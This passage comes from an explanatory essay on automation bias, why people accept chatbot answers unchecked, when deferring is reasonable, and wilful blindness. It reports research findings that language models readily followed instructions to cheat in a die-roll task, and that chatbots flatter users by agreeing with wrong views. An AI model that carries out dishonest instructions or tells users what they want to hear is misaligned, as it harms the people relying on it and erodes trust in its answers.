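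The reverse is also plausible, since someone who notices an invented detail has a reason to doubt the verdict. The survey asked about errors before agreement, which makes this more likely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording people's opinions beforehand, then randomly assigning them flawed reasoning that supports or opposes those opinions.

In the puzzle experiments, people may have accepted the chatbot's wrong answers partly because those answers often matched their own first guesses. But people also seem to have copied the AI's answers about obscure film details, where many would have had no guess of their own.

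Flattering chatbots would make it common for answers to match what users already think. If people rate a reply higher when it supports their view, training on their ratings can favour support over accuracy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models agree with users even when the users are wrong, and that people prefer replies that share their views. It also cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, whose title states that flattering AI "promotes dependence". Dependence is closely related to accepting answers without checking, but none of these findings shows that people miss errors because a chatbot agrees with them.

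Their own experiment suggests that people don't always want agreement. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite decision, and people chose this adviser most often, 40% of the time.

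They may have wanted to hear a good case for the other side. However, the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, so some people may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The experiment also measured which adviser people would ask, but not how closely they would examine its answer.

### Shared responsibility

People who follow a machine may feel less to blame if it turns out to be wrong, or may assume that someone else will catch the mistake. If so, they are likely to check less when others share the responsibility than when it clearly falls on them.

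Some findings fit this account. Mosier's pilots checked the automation more often if they felt more accountable, though this was only a correlation. Many of the Canadian judges and lawyers liked software that lowered their own risk. Skitka's study of paired students gives stronger evidence. On average, students missed about 31% of the events on which the aid was silent. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss only about 10%, yet having a partner made no significant difference. The partners may have relied on each other, but they may also have relied on the same aid, and the second student also had sums to do.

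Other findings fit less well with the idea that people like to hand responsibility to a machine. Most users in F-Secure's survey accepted responsibility for checking, but only a minority checked regularly. In the experiment with the three advisers, participants also imagined using them for new tasks. They chose to use none of the advisers in 12% of cases when they would only be asking for advice, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them on the same tasks. If people liked handing over responsibility, we would expect them to be more willing to let an adviser act for them, although these choices had no real consequences.

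Park, Varadarajan and colleagues also cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues, which reports that delegating tasks to AI can increase dishonest behaviour. This is evidence that handing work to a machine can change how people behave, but it concerns honesty rather than checking. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences they have yet to test.

### Lost skill

Someone who hands a task to a machine practises it less. If their skill fades, checking the machine's work takes them more effort and exposes fewer errors, however motivated they are.

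Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. The study was observational and covered colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera, at several medical centres. Because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, a decline in their unaided performance could also reflect changes in their patients or workload, or in which cases they examined without AI.

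The study also can't show that deferring to the AI did the damage, because a doctor who argued with it over every case would have been exposed to it too. It measured how well doctors worked alone, which is a related but different skill from catching an AI's mistakes.

Even if people really do get worse at working without AI, they may not have lost a skill. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. A doctor may miss a growth because she is bored, even though she still has the skill to recognise it. Boredom should pass fairly quickly once people are used to working alone again, whereas a lost skill should take longer to rebuild. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning trainees to work with or without AI for months,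 then testing all of them without it several times.

Lost skill can't explain the chatbot experiments, in which people adopted wrong answers within minutes of opening the chat. But it could strengthen the other causes over years, because people who rarely work out answers themselves would find a machine's answers harder to check.

### Does "System 3" explain more?

Shaw and Nave define System 3 as reasoning that happens outside the brain, runs automatically, depends on data and responds to the user. The older account has only an intuitive and a deliberate system, and people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave argue that a ready-made answer can prevent this, because nothing prompts people to think further if the answer arrives before they have formed a view or sounds settled enough to remove doubt.

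Besides offloading and surrender, another proposed route is "autopilot", in which a person adopts the AI's reply without even the brief intuition that can come before surrender. An AI can also make people deliberate more, for example when its answer is unexpected.

The older accounts can explain the main findings from the puzzles as well:

| Finding | Explanation with System 3 | Explanation without it |
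|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's | People adopted its answers in place of their own reasoning | People followed advice from a source they thought reliable |
| Time pressure somewhat increased surrender | Hurried people are less likely to notice a conflict | Checking costs more when time is short |
| Pay and feedback led people to override more wrong answers | They prompted people to deliberate again | Pay makes checking more worthwhile, and feedback reveals errors |
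| People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers | Trust makes people less likely to deliberate | People who expect few errors see less point in checking |
| People with the chatbot were more confident | They treated its answers as authoritative | Advice from a second source usually justifies more confidence |

Shaw and Nave describe surrender as a broader disposition than automation bias, but they measured it by counting commission errors. A single session of seven puzzles can't establish a disposition. They expect people who surrender to write shorter justifications, but they don't report data on those justifications. They report how often people overrode the chatbot and how confident people were, and those measures can't separate surrender from autopilot.

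They also found that the more often people used the chatbot, the more closely their accuracy followed the chatbot's, which they call a dose–response relationship. This pattern is weaker evidence of causation than it would be in a drug trial, where researchers assign the doses, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. The pattern would also appear with any source people copy from, since a student who copies more from a textbook shares more of its mistakes.

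The puzzles also don't show that the source has to be artificial, because Shaw and Nave had no group that received the same answers from a person. The best sign that AI itself matters comes from the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which the same advice had a significant effect only when it was labelled as coming from an AI. This result is compatible with System 3, but equally compatible with players expecting an AI to predict strangers better than an expert could.

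Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe an AI's reasoning is their own, and may not know when or why they deferred to it. Neither the attention account nor the effort account implies this. Someone who wrongly remembers working out an answer has little reason to check it. Mosier's pilots remembered warning signs that the simulator had never shown, which suggests that memory can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers could test Shaw and Nave's claim by asking people, some days after a session, which of their answers had come from the chatbot.

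## Is it a mistake to accept a machine's answer?

Accepting a machine's answer is often not a mistake. Nobody can check everything, and people who defer to a source that is right more often than they are will usually make fewer mistakes than if they trusted themselves. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, a chatbot would have raised people's average accuracy even if it had been right only a little more than a third of the time. But people accepted its wrong answers nearly as readily as its right ones, though they could have told them apart with a little arithmetic. In other tasks people made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice.

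### The case for deferring

People take most of what they know on someone else's word. A patient swallows the tablets a doctor prescribes without reading the clinical trials, and even a patient who read them would be trusting the researchers who ran them. Checking usually means turning to another source, so people can choose whom to defer to and about what, but they can't avoid deferring altogether.

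Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be the best choice, for example when assessing risks. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article on their work, adds that people have always deferred to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers.

Accepting a machine's answer can be the better choice when the machine is more accurate than the person. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of questions of some kind, a person is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the chatbot is right on 27% of the questions, and only the person is right on 7%. So when just one of them is right, it is the chatbot about four times out of five. A person who overrides the chatbot at every disagreement will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. To gain from overriding, they need some further clue about when they are right and the chatbot is wrong.

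This argument works only if the person knows how reliable the source is on the question at hand. A doctor's licence and specialty give patients a rough idea, but a chatbot answers questions on every subject. In the Wharton article, Shaw adds that human experts hedge and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts people to weigh what they hear. An AI, by contrast, "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". Steven Schwartz may well have had good answers from ChatGPT before he asked it for court decisions, but they would have been little evidence that it could cite real ones.

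The argument also concerns only how often people reach the right answer. A judge or a doctor may owe it to other people to judge the case themselves, however good the machine is.

### How good does a chatbot have to be?

The puzzle experiments allow a rough calculation of when a fallible chatbot is still worth having. In Study 1, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, then

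expected accuracy = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

This passes 45.8% when *p* is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have helped people on average. The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds.

| Condition | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.31 |
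| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.53 |

Pay and feedback raised the threshold because they made people better at solving puzzles alone, so the chatbot had to be more accurate to help them. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with pay and feedback did no better with it (63.3%) than without it (64.2%). The thresholds from Study 3 are less certain than the one from Study 1 because each person in Study 3 did only one puzzle alone.

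In all three cases the threshold is below people's accuracy when working alone, so they did better than if they had copied the chatbot on randomly chosen puzzles and solved the rest themselves. With random copying, they would have broken even only when the chatbot was as accurate as they were. They did better either because they tended to ask about puzzles they would have got wrong or because they rejected some of the bad answers.

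The formula assumes that people would behave the same way at every level of reliability, but Shaw and Nave tested only one. If a chatbot were right a fifth of the time, people would probably notice and stop asking it, and their accuracy would move back towards 45.8%. If it were right 95% of the time, someone who copied every answer would score 95%, but the formula predicts an accuracy of only 69%, because people in Study 1 opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. Copying every answer would beat what people did once the chatbot was right more than about 52% of the time.

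The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally bad and ignores the option of not answering, which matters when a wrong answer does damage. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third film-question experiment, people without AI who had money at stake got 27% of the questions right, declined to answer 41% and got 32% wrong. A right answer won as much as a wrong one lost, so they lost slightly overall. Someone who copied an AI's answer to every question would get as many right if the AI was right 27% of the time, but would match their financial result only if it was right about 48% of the time.

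### Readiness to accept and the ability to tell

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for reading radar screens, separates a person's readiness to accept advice from their discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It measures discrimination by

*d′* = *z*(follow rate when the advice is right) − *z*(follow rate when it is wrong)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of zero, whether they follow nearly all of it or hardly any. The average of the two *z* values measures readiness to accept advice. It is zero for someone who accepts and rejects advice about equally often, and rises as they accept more.

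In Study 1, people followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, which become 1.45 and 0.83, so *d′* is about 0.6. The follow rates in the other experiments give these values:

| Condition | Discrimination (*d′*) | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 0.3 | 1.0 |
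| Study 3, pay and feedback | 1.2 | 0.8 |

*d′* can be translated into how often people would pick the right chatbot answer if they saw it beside a wrong one. Under the theory's standard assumptions, people with a *d′* of 0.3 would pick the right answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That rises to about 67% with a *d′* of 0.6 and 81% with 1.2.

In Study 3, pay and feedback roughly quadrupled discrimination (*d′*) and only slightly lowered people's readiness to follow the chatbot's advice, so people became choosier without becoming much more suspicious of the chatbot in general. In Study 2, people with a deadline followed less of the chatbot's advice, and their *d′* fell slightly below zero, although the difference from people without a deadline may be chance.

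These values come from pooled averages, and only from puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so people who asked often count for more than people who asked once. Pooling also tends to understate how well the typical person tells correct answers from wrong ones, because it mixes people who accept almost anything with people who accept little. Nobody recorded what participants thought before they asked, so someone who had already solved the puzzle and then saw the chatbot agree counts as having followed good advice, which means *d′* here partly measures skill at puzzles.

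### Throwing out good advice

Research on how people use algorithms began with a worry about the opposite mistake, rejecting an algorithm's answer, which Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 as algorithm aversion. Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's in structured tasks. Shaw and Nave present the two as compatible, since aversion sets in after people have seen an algorithm fail. This fits their experiments, in which most participants never found out which answers were wrong and so had little reason to distrust the algorithm.

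Whether it is a mistake to abandon a tool after an error depends on how the person has seen it perform before. Suppose someone thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is good falls from one in two to one in nine, and dropping it may make sense. If the error comes after nineteen right answers, the chance that it is good is still above 99%.

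Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this kind of judgement in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. Teams drafted two agents for each game from a pool of 16. The agents appeared under nicknames, so teams could learn how good they were only by playing with them. In one part of the game, agents could buzz in and answer on their own. A wrong buzz could lose the team points and shut all its members out of the question, but a team could mute an agent.

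Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Their timing was poor, though. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best one available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance, which no real team could match. Teams muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. The early decisions were further off, coming nearly ten questions too soon in a game of twenty, so some teams went without a helpful agent for about half the game.

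In the other part, the team first agreed on an answer without AI, then saw its two agents' answers, with their confidence and an explanation, before giving a final answer. When the team's first answer was wrong and an agent had the right one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When the team's first answer was right, it switched to an agent's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. These players under-relied on the agents more than they over-relied on them, but both were rare.

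The 1.7% measures something different from the 73% to 80% of wrong answers that most people followed in the puzzle experiments. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that people followed, while Gor and colleagues count over-reliance only when a team gave up a right answer. In about half of the decisions Gor and colleagues studied, the players had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The agents were right in 73.4% of these cases. So in roughly 13% of all decisions, a team without an answer it was confident in took a wrong one from an agent, and these cases don't count as over-reliance unless the team gave up a right answer.

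Under-reliance was much higher when a team was wrong and one agent repeated its wrong answer. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Agreement from a machine can therefore make people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, because it reinforces what they already believe.

### People and AI together

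A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024, cited in Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). If people were good at telling right advice from wrong, the two together would have beaten either one alone.

Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two partners is a demanding test, because the team can fall short of that partner and still do better than the person alone. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance. The 2024 trial of physicians was an extreme case, because GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians did, whether or not they used it.

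It becomes harder to add something as the machine gets better. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one, and overriding raises accuracy only if

(share of wrong advice rejected) / (share of right advice rejected) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

If an AI is right 75% of the time, people who reject some of its advice will do better than if they accepted everything only if they are more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than nineteen times as likely.

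Mishra and colleagues ran such an experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a recommendation from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Some participants got only the AI's overall verdict. Others also got separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, a written explanation, or all of these.

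| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | *d′* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.3 | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.2 | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 60% | 0.3 | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 0.4 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose with each addition, but mostly because people followed the AI more often. They hardly improved at telling when it was wrong. The AI was right three times out of four, so agreeing with it more often produced more right decisions than wrong ones. People who saw the separate verdicts rejected significantly less of the wrong advice. A product team that looked only at the last column might miss this and conclude that the richer display had helped people think.

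The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdict on the photographs matched the verdict on the technical details. People took the agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had made sure that agreement did not make a correct answer more likely.

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, everyone would have scored better on average by accepting every AI recommendation. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. At best, they were about one and a half times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice, but they needed to be three times as likely for overriding to be worthwhile. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice left people better off. It also doesn't show which decisions people reached before reading the recommendation.

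The quiz teams did much better:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Study 1) | 45.8% | about 50% | about 51% |
| Used-car prices | not measured | 75% | 61.8% to 66.9% |
| Quiz questions | 42.8% | 59.4% for an agent picked at random | 81.7% |

Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored only 77.6% on the quiz questions. The teams beat that by combining the agents' knowledge with their own. Gor and colleagues had asked their writers for questions that people and AI would get wrong in different places, so each side had something to add. The two agents also came from different builders, and their agreement was a useful sign that an answer was right. The researchers reviewed recordings of the games and found that teams who revised an answer because the agents agreed were always right. The gain over people alone may be somewhat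 inflated, because a team's first answer didn't count towards its score and the players may have put less effort into it.

The players also improved with practice. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They could hear the right answers as the game went on, and they had an incentive to do well, unlike the people in the used-car study, who received a fixed payment.

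### How often are assistants wrong now?

Whether deference is reasonable depends on *p*, and nobody has a single figure for it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest recent tests run outside the AI companies. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

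The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes more than factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, much of it from Gemini, which had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. On accuracy alone, ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 20% of the answers had major problems, such as invented details or outdated information. It adds that on questions about the BBC's own news, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%.

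The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). But the journalists tested 2025 versions of the assistants, and later versions may do better.

A newer test by the start-up Forum AI does not suggest the problem has gone away. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions in all. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52%, so the other three would have averaged about 31% if all four answered the same number of election questions. An AI model that the company built with experts graded the answers, and it may have marked some correct ones as wrong.

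Forum AI also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds more widely, people who judge answers by their polish would do worse than people who ignore it. A reader who is good at judging the quality of human writing could end up with a negative *d′*.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached a milder verdict in its 2026 *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive civic questions. The failures followed a pattern of presenting outdated figures or policies as current and describing rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some chatbots also answered the same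 question differently on different days.

A pattern like that is more useful to readers than an average because they can set a different level of trust for each kind of question, even if they can't spot a particular error. It suggests accepting the machine's answers on facts that rarely change and checking its answers on facts that depend on a date or a place. A lawyer could do the same with citations.

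These tests don't measure how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. The testers chose topics where mistakes would matter, such as elections and asylum support, but people also ask chatbots about many other things. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. An assistant that is right about 98% of its claims could still make at least one error in about 18% of answers that contain ten claims, if the errors are independent. Someone who needs only one of those claims faces a much smaller risk than someone who forwards the whole answer.

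All of these rates are far better than the 36% at which the chatbot began to help in the puzzle experiment, but the people in that experiment would otherwise have had to work out a trick puzzle alone. Someone with a question about the news can read an article by a reporter who covers the subject. If such articles are right 95% of the time and take two minutes to read, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is a poor substitute when the answer matters.

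### Is "bias" the right word?

A habit is a bias if it departs systematically from some standard, and researchers use more than one standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. They favour a strict definition, under which people do so if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system would get excellent results but fail this test, because they are complying without judging the advice.

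The definition makes sense for people whose job is to catch errors. A doctor who approves every suggestion adds nothing as a safeguard, even if the suggestions are good. But the definition is too strict as a standard for judging decisions. Someone who is less accurate than a tool, and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, gets the most answers right by accepting all of them. Following the tool is not a mistake in that case, although the person lacks the skill to check it.

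Judging people by results gives a different test. Signal detection theory says how ready people should be to accept advice if they want as many right decisions as possible:

best readiness = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *d′*

The formula gives zero for a tool that is right half the time, because good and bad advice are then equally common. Readiness should rise as the tool improves, and faster for people who are worse at telling good advice from bad. Running the formula backwards gives the reliability that would justify the readiness people showed.

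In Study 1 of the puzzle experiments, participants had a *d′* of 0.6 and a readiness of 1.1, which would suit a chatbot that is right about two-thirds of the time. That figure falls to about 60% after allowing for people who rejected a wrong answer but did not solve the puzzle. The chatbot was right only half the time, so people were too ready to accept its answers. But the researchers had made it much worse than the chatbots people were used to. Given what participants could reasonably have believed, they were if anything too cautious.

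The same calculation for the used-car study gives a tool that is right only 52% to 55% of the time, but the AI was right 75% of the time, so those people were clearly too reluctant to follow it. If "automation bias" meant a general tendency to trust machines too much, this experiment would be evidence against it and the other would be evidence for it. A high follow rate does not show such a tendency, because it may be the right response to a good tool.

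The term fits better if it refers to neglected evidence, as Jovchevski and colleagues propose. On the puzzles, the evidence was available to people. Discrimination rose sharply when they had pay and feedback, so many of them were able to do more than they did without them. For the used cars, it is less clear that people could have known better, because telling a fair price from a high one takes knowledge that occasional buyers may not have. Neither explanations nor extra verdicts gave them that knowledge.

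Even neglecting evidence can be reasonable when little depends on the answer, as when people earned nothing extra for solving a puzzle. But Schwartz had a client's case at stake and could easily have checked.

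## When is not checking a choice?

Not checking is a choice when someone suspects that something is wrong, could find out, and avoids doing so. American courts can treat that avoidance, but not ordinary carelessness, as knowledge. In experiments, about four in ten people pass up free information about whether their gain will hurt someone else. It is harder to show that people avoid checking machines for the same reason. In Britain's Post Office scandal, some people trusted faulty accounting software without looking into it, while others had good reason to doubt it but kept defending it.

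### The legal test

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness that American courts now use. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to the American company Sunbeam. The fryer it bought had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer did not infringe any of those he had found.

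SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The law forbids this only if the defendant knew about the infringement, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998. A lower court had held that deliberately disregarding a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose but still ruled for SEB, because the jury could have found that Pentalpha was wilfully blind. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it.

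The Court said that such a person "can almost be said to have actually known". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Supreme Court had let wilful blindness replace actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a law by treating the two as the same.

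The Court also distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The last column of the table applies each term to a manager who forwards a sales figure that a chatbot invented.

| State of mind | What it means | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should have known of a serious risk but did not | Has no idea that chatbots invent figures, though anyone in the job ought to |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | Knows that chatbots invent figures and forwards this one without looking |
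| Wilful blindness | Thinks the fact highly probable and acts to avoid confirming it | Thinks this figure is probably false and takes steps to avoid finding out |
| Knowledge | Knows the fact | Has compared the figure with the accounts and seen that it is false |

Most people who skip checking a chatbot's answer would not meet the test for wilful blindness. They know that chatbots make mistakes, but that is different from thinking that a particular answer is probably false. The third of users who told F-Secure that they rarely or never check may be negligent or reckless. To be wilfully blind, they would need some reason to doubt a particular answer, such as a letter from opposing lawyers saying that nobody can find the cases they cited.

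The requirement of deliberate action is also awkward to apply, because someone who wants to remain ignorant about a chatbot's answer can usually do so by doing nothing. But the Court gave particular weight to Pentalpha's failure to tell its lawyer about the copying, which spoiled a check the company had itself ordered. An employee who doubts a chatbot's figures and sends them to a colleague for review without saying where they came from does something similar. The colleague's approval would be worth little, as the lawyer's letter was.

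### Organisations that prefer not to know

Margaret Heffernan, a businesswoman and writer, popularised the term in her book *Wilful Blindness* (2011). She had come across it in the trial of the chief executives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. She uses it for people who fail to see what threatens their beliefs, relationships or position, often without realising it. She blames obedience, conformity and exhaustion, among other causes. Nik Gowing and Chris Langdon later used the term similarly in their study of leaders.

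This wider use drops both parts of the legal test. A tired employee who overlooks a warning may suspect nothing and take no steps to avoid the truth. Heffernan's account may explain how a company misses a danger that seems obvious afterwards, but it doesn't show that anyone there deserves the blame the law attaches to wilful blindness.

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, take a position between the two. They look at people who are disinclined to find out what they could, and perhaps should, know in their jobs. They exclude deliberate deception, such as the tobacco industry's, and legitimate ignorance, where nobody could expect a person in that role to know. They treat wilful ignorance as a matter of degree that depends on how much a person wants not to know and how hard finding out is or seems to be. These two factors give four typical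 situations.

| Situation | Wish not to know | Finding out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reified | Strong | Hard | Employees never discuss a taboo subject |
| Defensive | Strong | Easy | A senior partner at a bank ignores the hidden risks of the securities it sold before the 2008 crash |
| Ambiguous | Weak | Hard | A new trader sells the same securities and struggles to understand them |
| Transformable | Weak | Easy | A school principal has doubts about some teachers but hasn't visited their classrooms |

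The two bank employees sell the same products and check equally little, but the partner has the experience and access to see the risks. In the school, a new principal who went into the classrooms was enough to change the situation. Alvesson and colleagues think people can also move from one situation to another when, for example, a newcomer asks questions. They trace the wish not to know to professional rules, organisational habits and the division of labour, as well as to personal motives, so an employee who says "I am not paid to think" may be describing the job accurately.

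They don't think all wilful ignorance is bad, since nobody can pay attention to everything. Their account rests on earlier studies and their own experience of organisations, and it would be difficult to test. They say that how knowable something is depends heavily on how motivated people are to find out. If so, a manager who doesn't want to know will also tend to find the facts hard to get, and a researcher can't easily tell that manager from one who wants the facts but struggles to get them.

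### Experiments on chosen ignorance

An experimenter can make the facts equally easy for everyone to get. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang did this in a 2007 experiment in which a student chose between two payments, A and B, for themselves and an anonymous partner. A always paid the student a dollar more. How much A paid the partner depended on which version of the game they were playing.

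| Version | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | $6 to the student, $1 to the partner | $5 to each |
| No conflict | $6 to the student, $5 to the partner | $5 to the student, $1 to the partner |

Some students knew that they were playing the conflict version, and 74% of them gave up the dollar and chose B. Others saw only their own payments and knew that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button for free to learn which version they had, but 44% did not. In this second group, only 38% of the students playing the conflict version chose B.

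The students who didn't click had an excuse. Without knowing the version, a student could expect the partner to get $3 on average from either choice, since A would pay $1 or $5 and B would pay $5 or $1. Taking the extra dollar therefore cost the partner nothing on average. The harm to some partners came from the decision not to click, which was easier for a student to overlook.

Both groups in that experiment were small, but many researchers have since run versions of it. Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results in a 2023 meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. They found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they were given it.

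Vu and colleagues think many people avoid the information so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves. Two findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete. First, people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people the researchers simply told, so whether people look partly depends on how much they care. Someone who would take the extra dollar anyway has no use for the information. Second, Dana's game counted students as avoiding the truth even if they had just paid no attention to the button. In a 2014 experiment, Zachary Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing.

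Grossman's result matters for chatbots because they also leave people ignorant, by default, of whether an answer is right. Someone who does nothing after reading an answer has not checked it, but only some of these people will be avoiding information.

Chosen ignorance probably explains little of the behaviour in the chatbot experiments of Shaw and Nave or of Marcoccia and colleagues. Their participants had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and when money was at stake, they earned it by being right. Chosen ignorance is a more likely explanation when the machine's error would suit the user, as when a forecast justifies a bonus or a hiring program rejects candidates a manager would rather not interview.

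An experiment modelled on Dana's could test this. Researchers would show people an AI's recommendation and offer a free look at its explanation or its record of errors. Half of the participants would earn a bonus at someone else's expense if they followed the recommendation, and the other half would earn nothing for following it. If fewer people in the first group chose to look, that would be evidence of avoidance.

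### Handing dishonest work to a machine

People can also avoid knowledge by giving vague instructions. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in their 2025 *Nature* paper on delegation and dishonesty. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine that reported for them.

Some people instructed the machine by writing explicit rules, such as which number it should report after a roll of one. Others chose the examples it would learn from, and the rest set a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters of those who wrote rules and fewer than one in six of those who used the dial.

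A person who cheats by giving the machine explicit rules has to write down the lie. The dial let people ask for profit without saying how the machine should get it. This isn't automation bias, since nobody mistook a false report for a true one. It isn't a clean case of wilful blindness either, because the only way to earn more than the die allowed was to report false numbers, and anyone who turned the dial to profit could hardly have doubted that this would happen.

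Office work leaves more room for real ignorance. A manager who asks an AI agent to cut the company's tax bill may not know whether it will find a legitimate relief or invent an expense. If the bill comes back implausibly low and the manager doesn't open the agent's activity log, they come close to meeting the Supreme Court's test. They suspect something, could easily find out, and leave the log closed because of what it might contain.

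A human subordinate makes this kind of ignorance harder to maintain, because they may refuse or ask what the boss means. Köbis and colleagues also gave written instructions to people and language models, and the models were far more likely to follow instructions that called for outright cheating. Adding prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. The experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers, so they don't show how often managers would give such instructions in a company where colleagues could find out.

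### What Horizon did, and who knew

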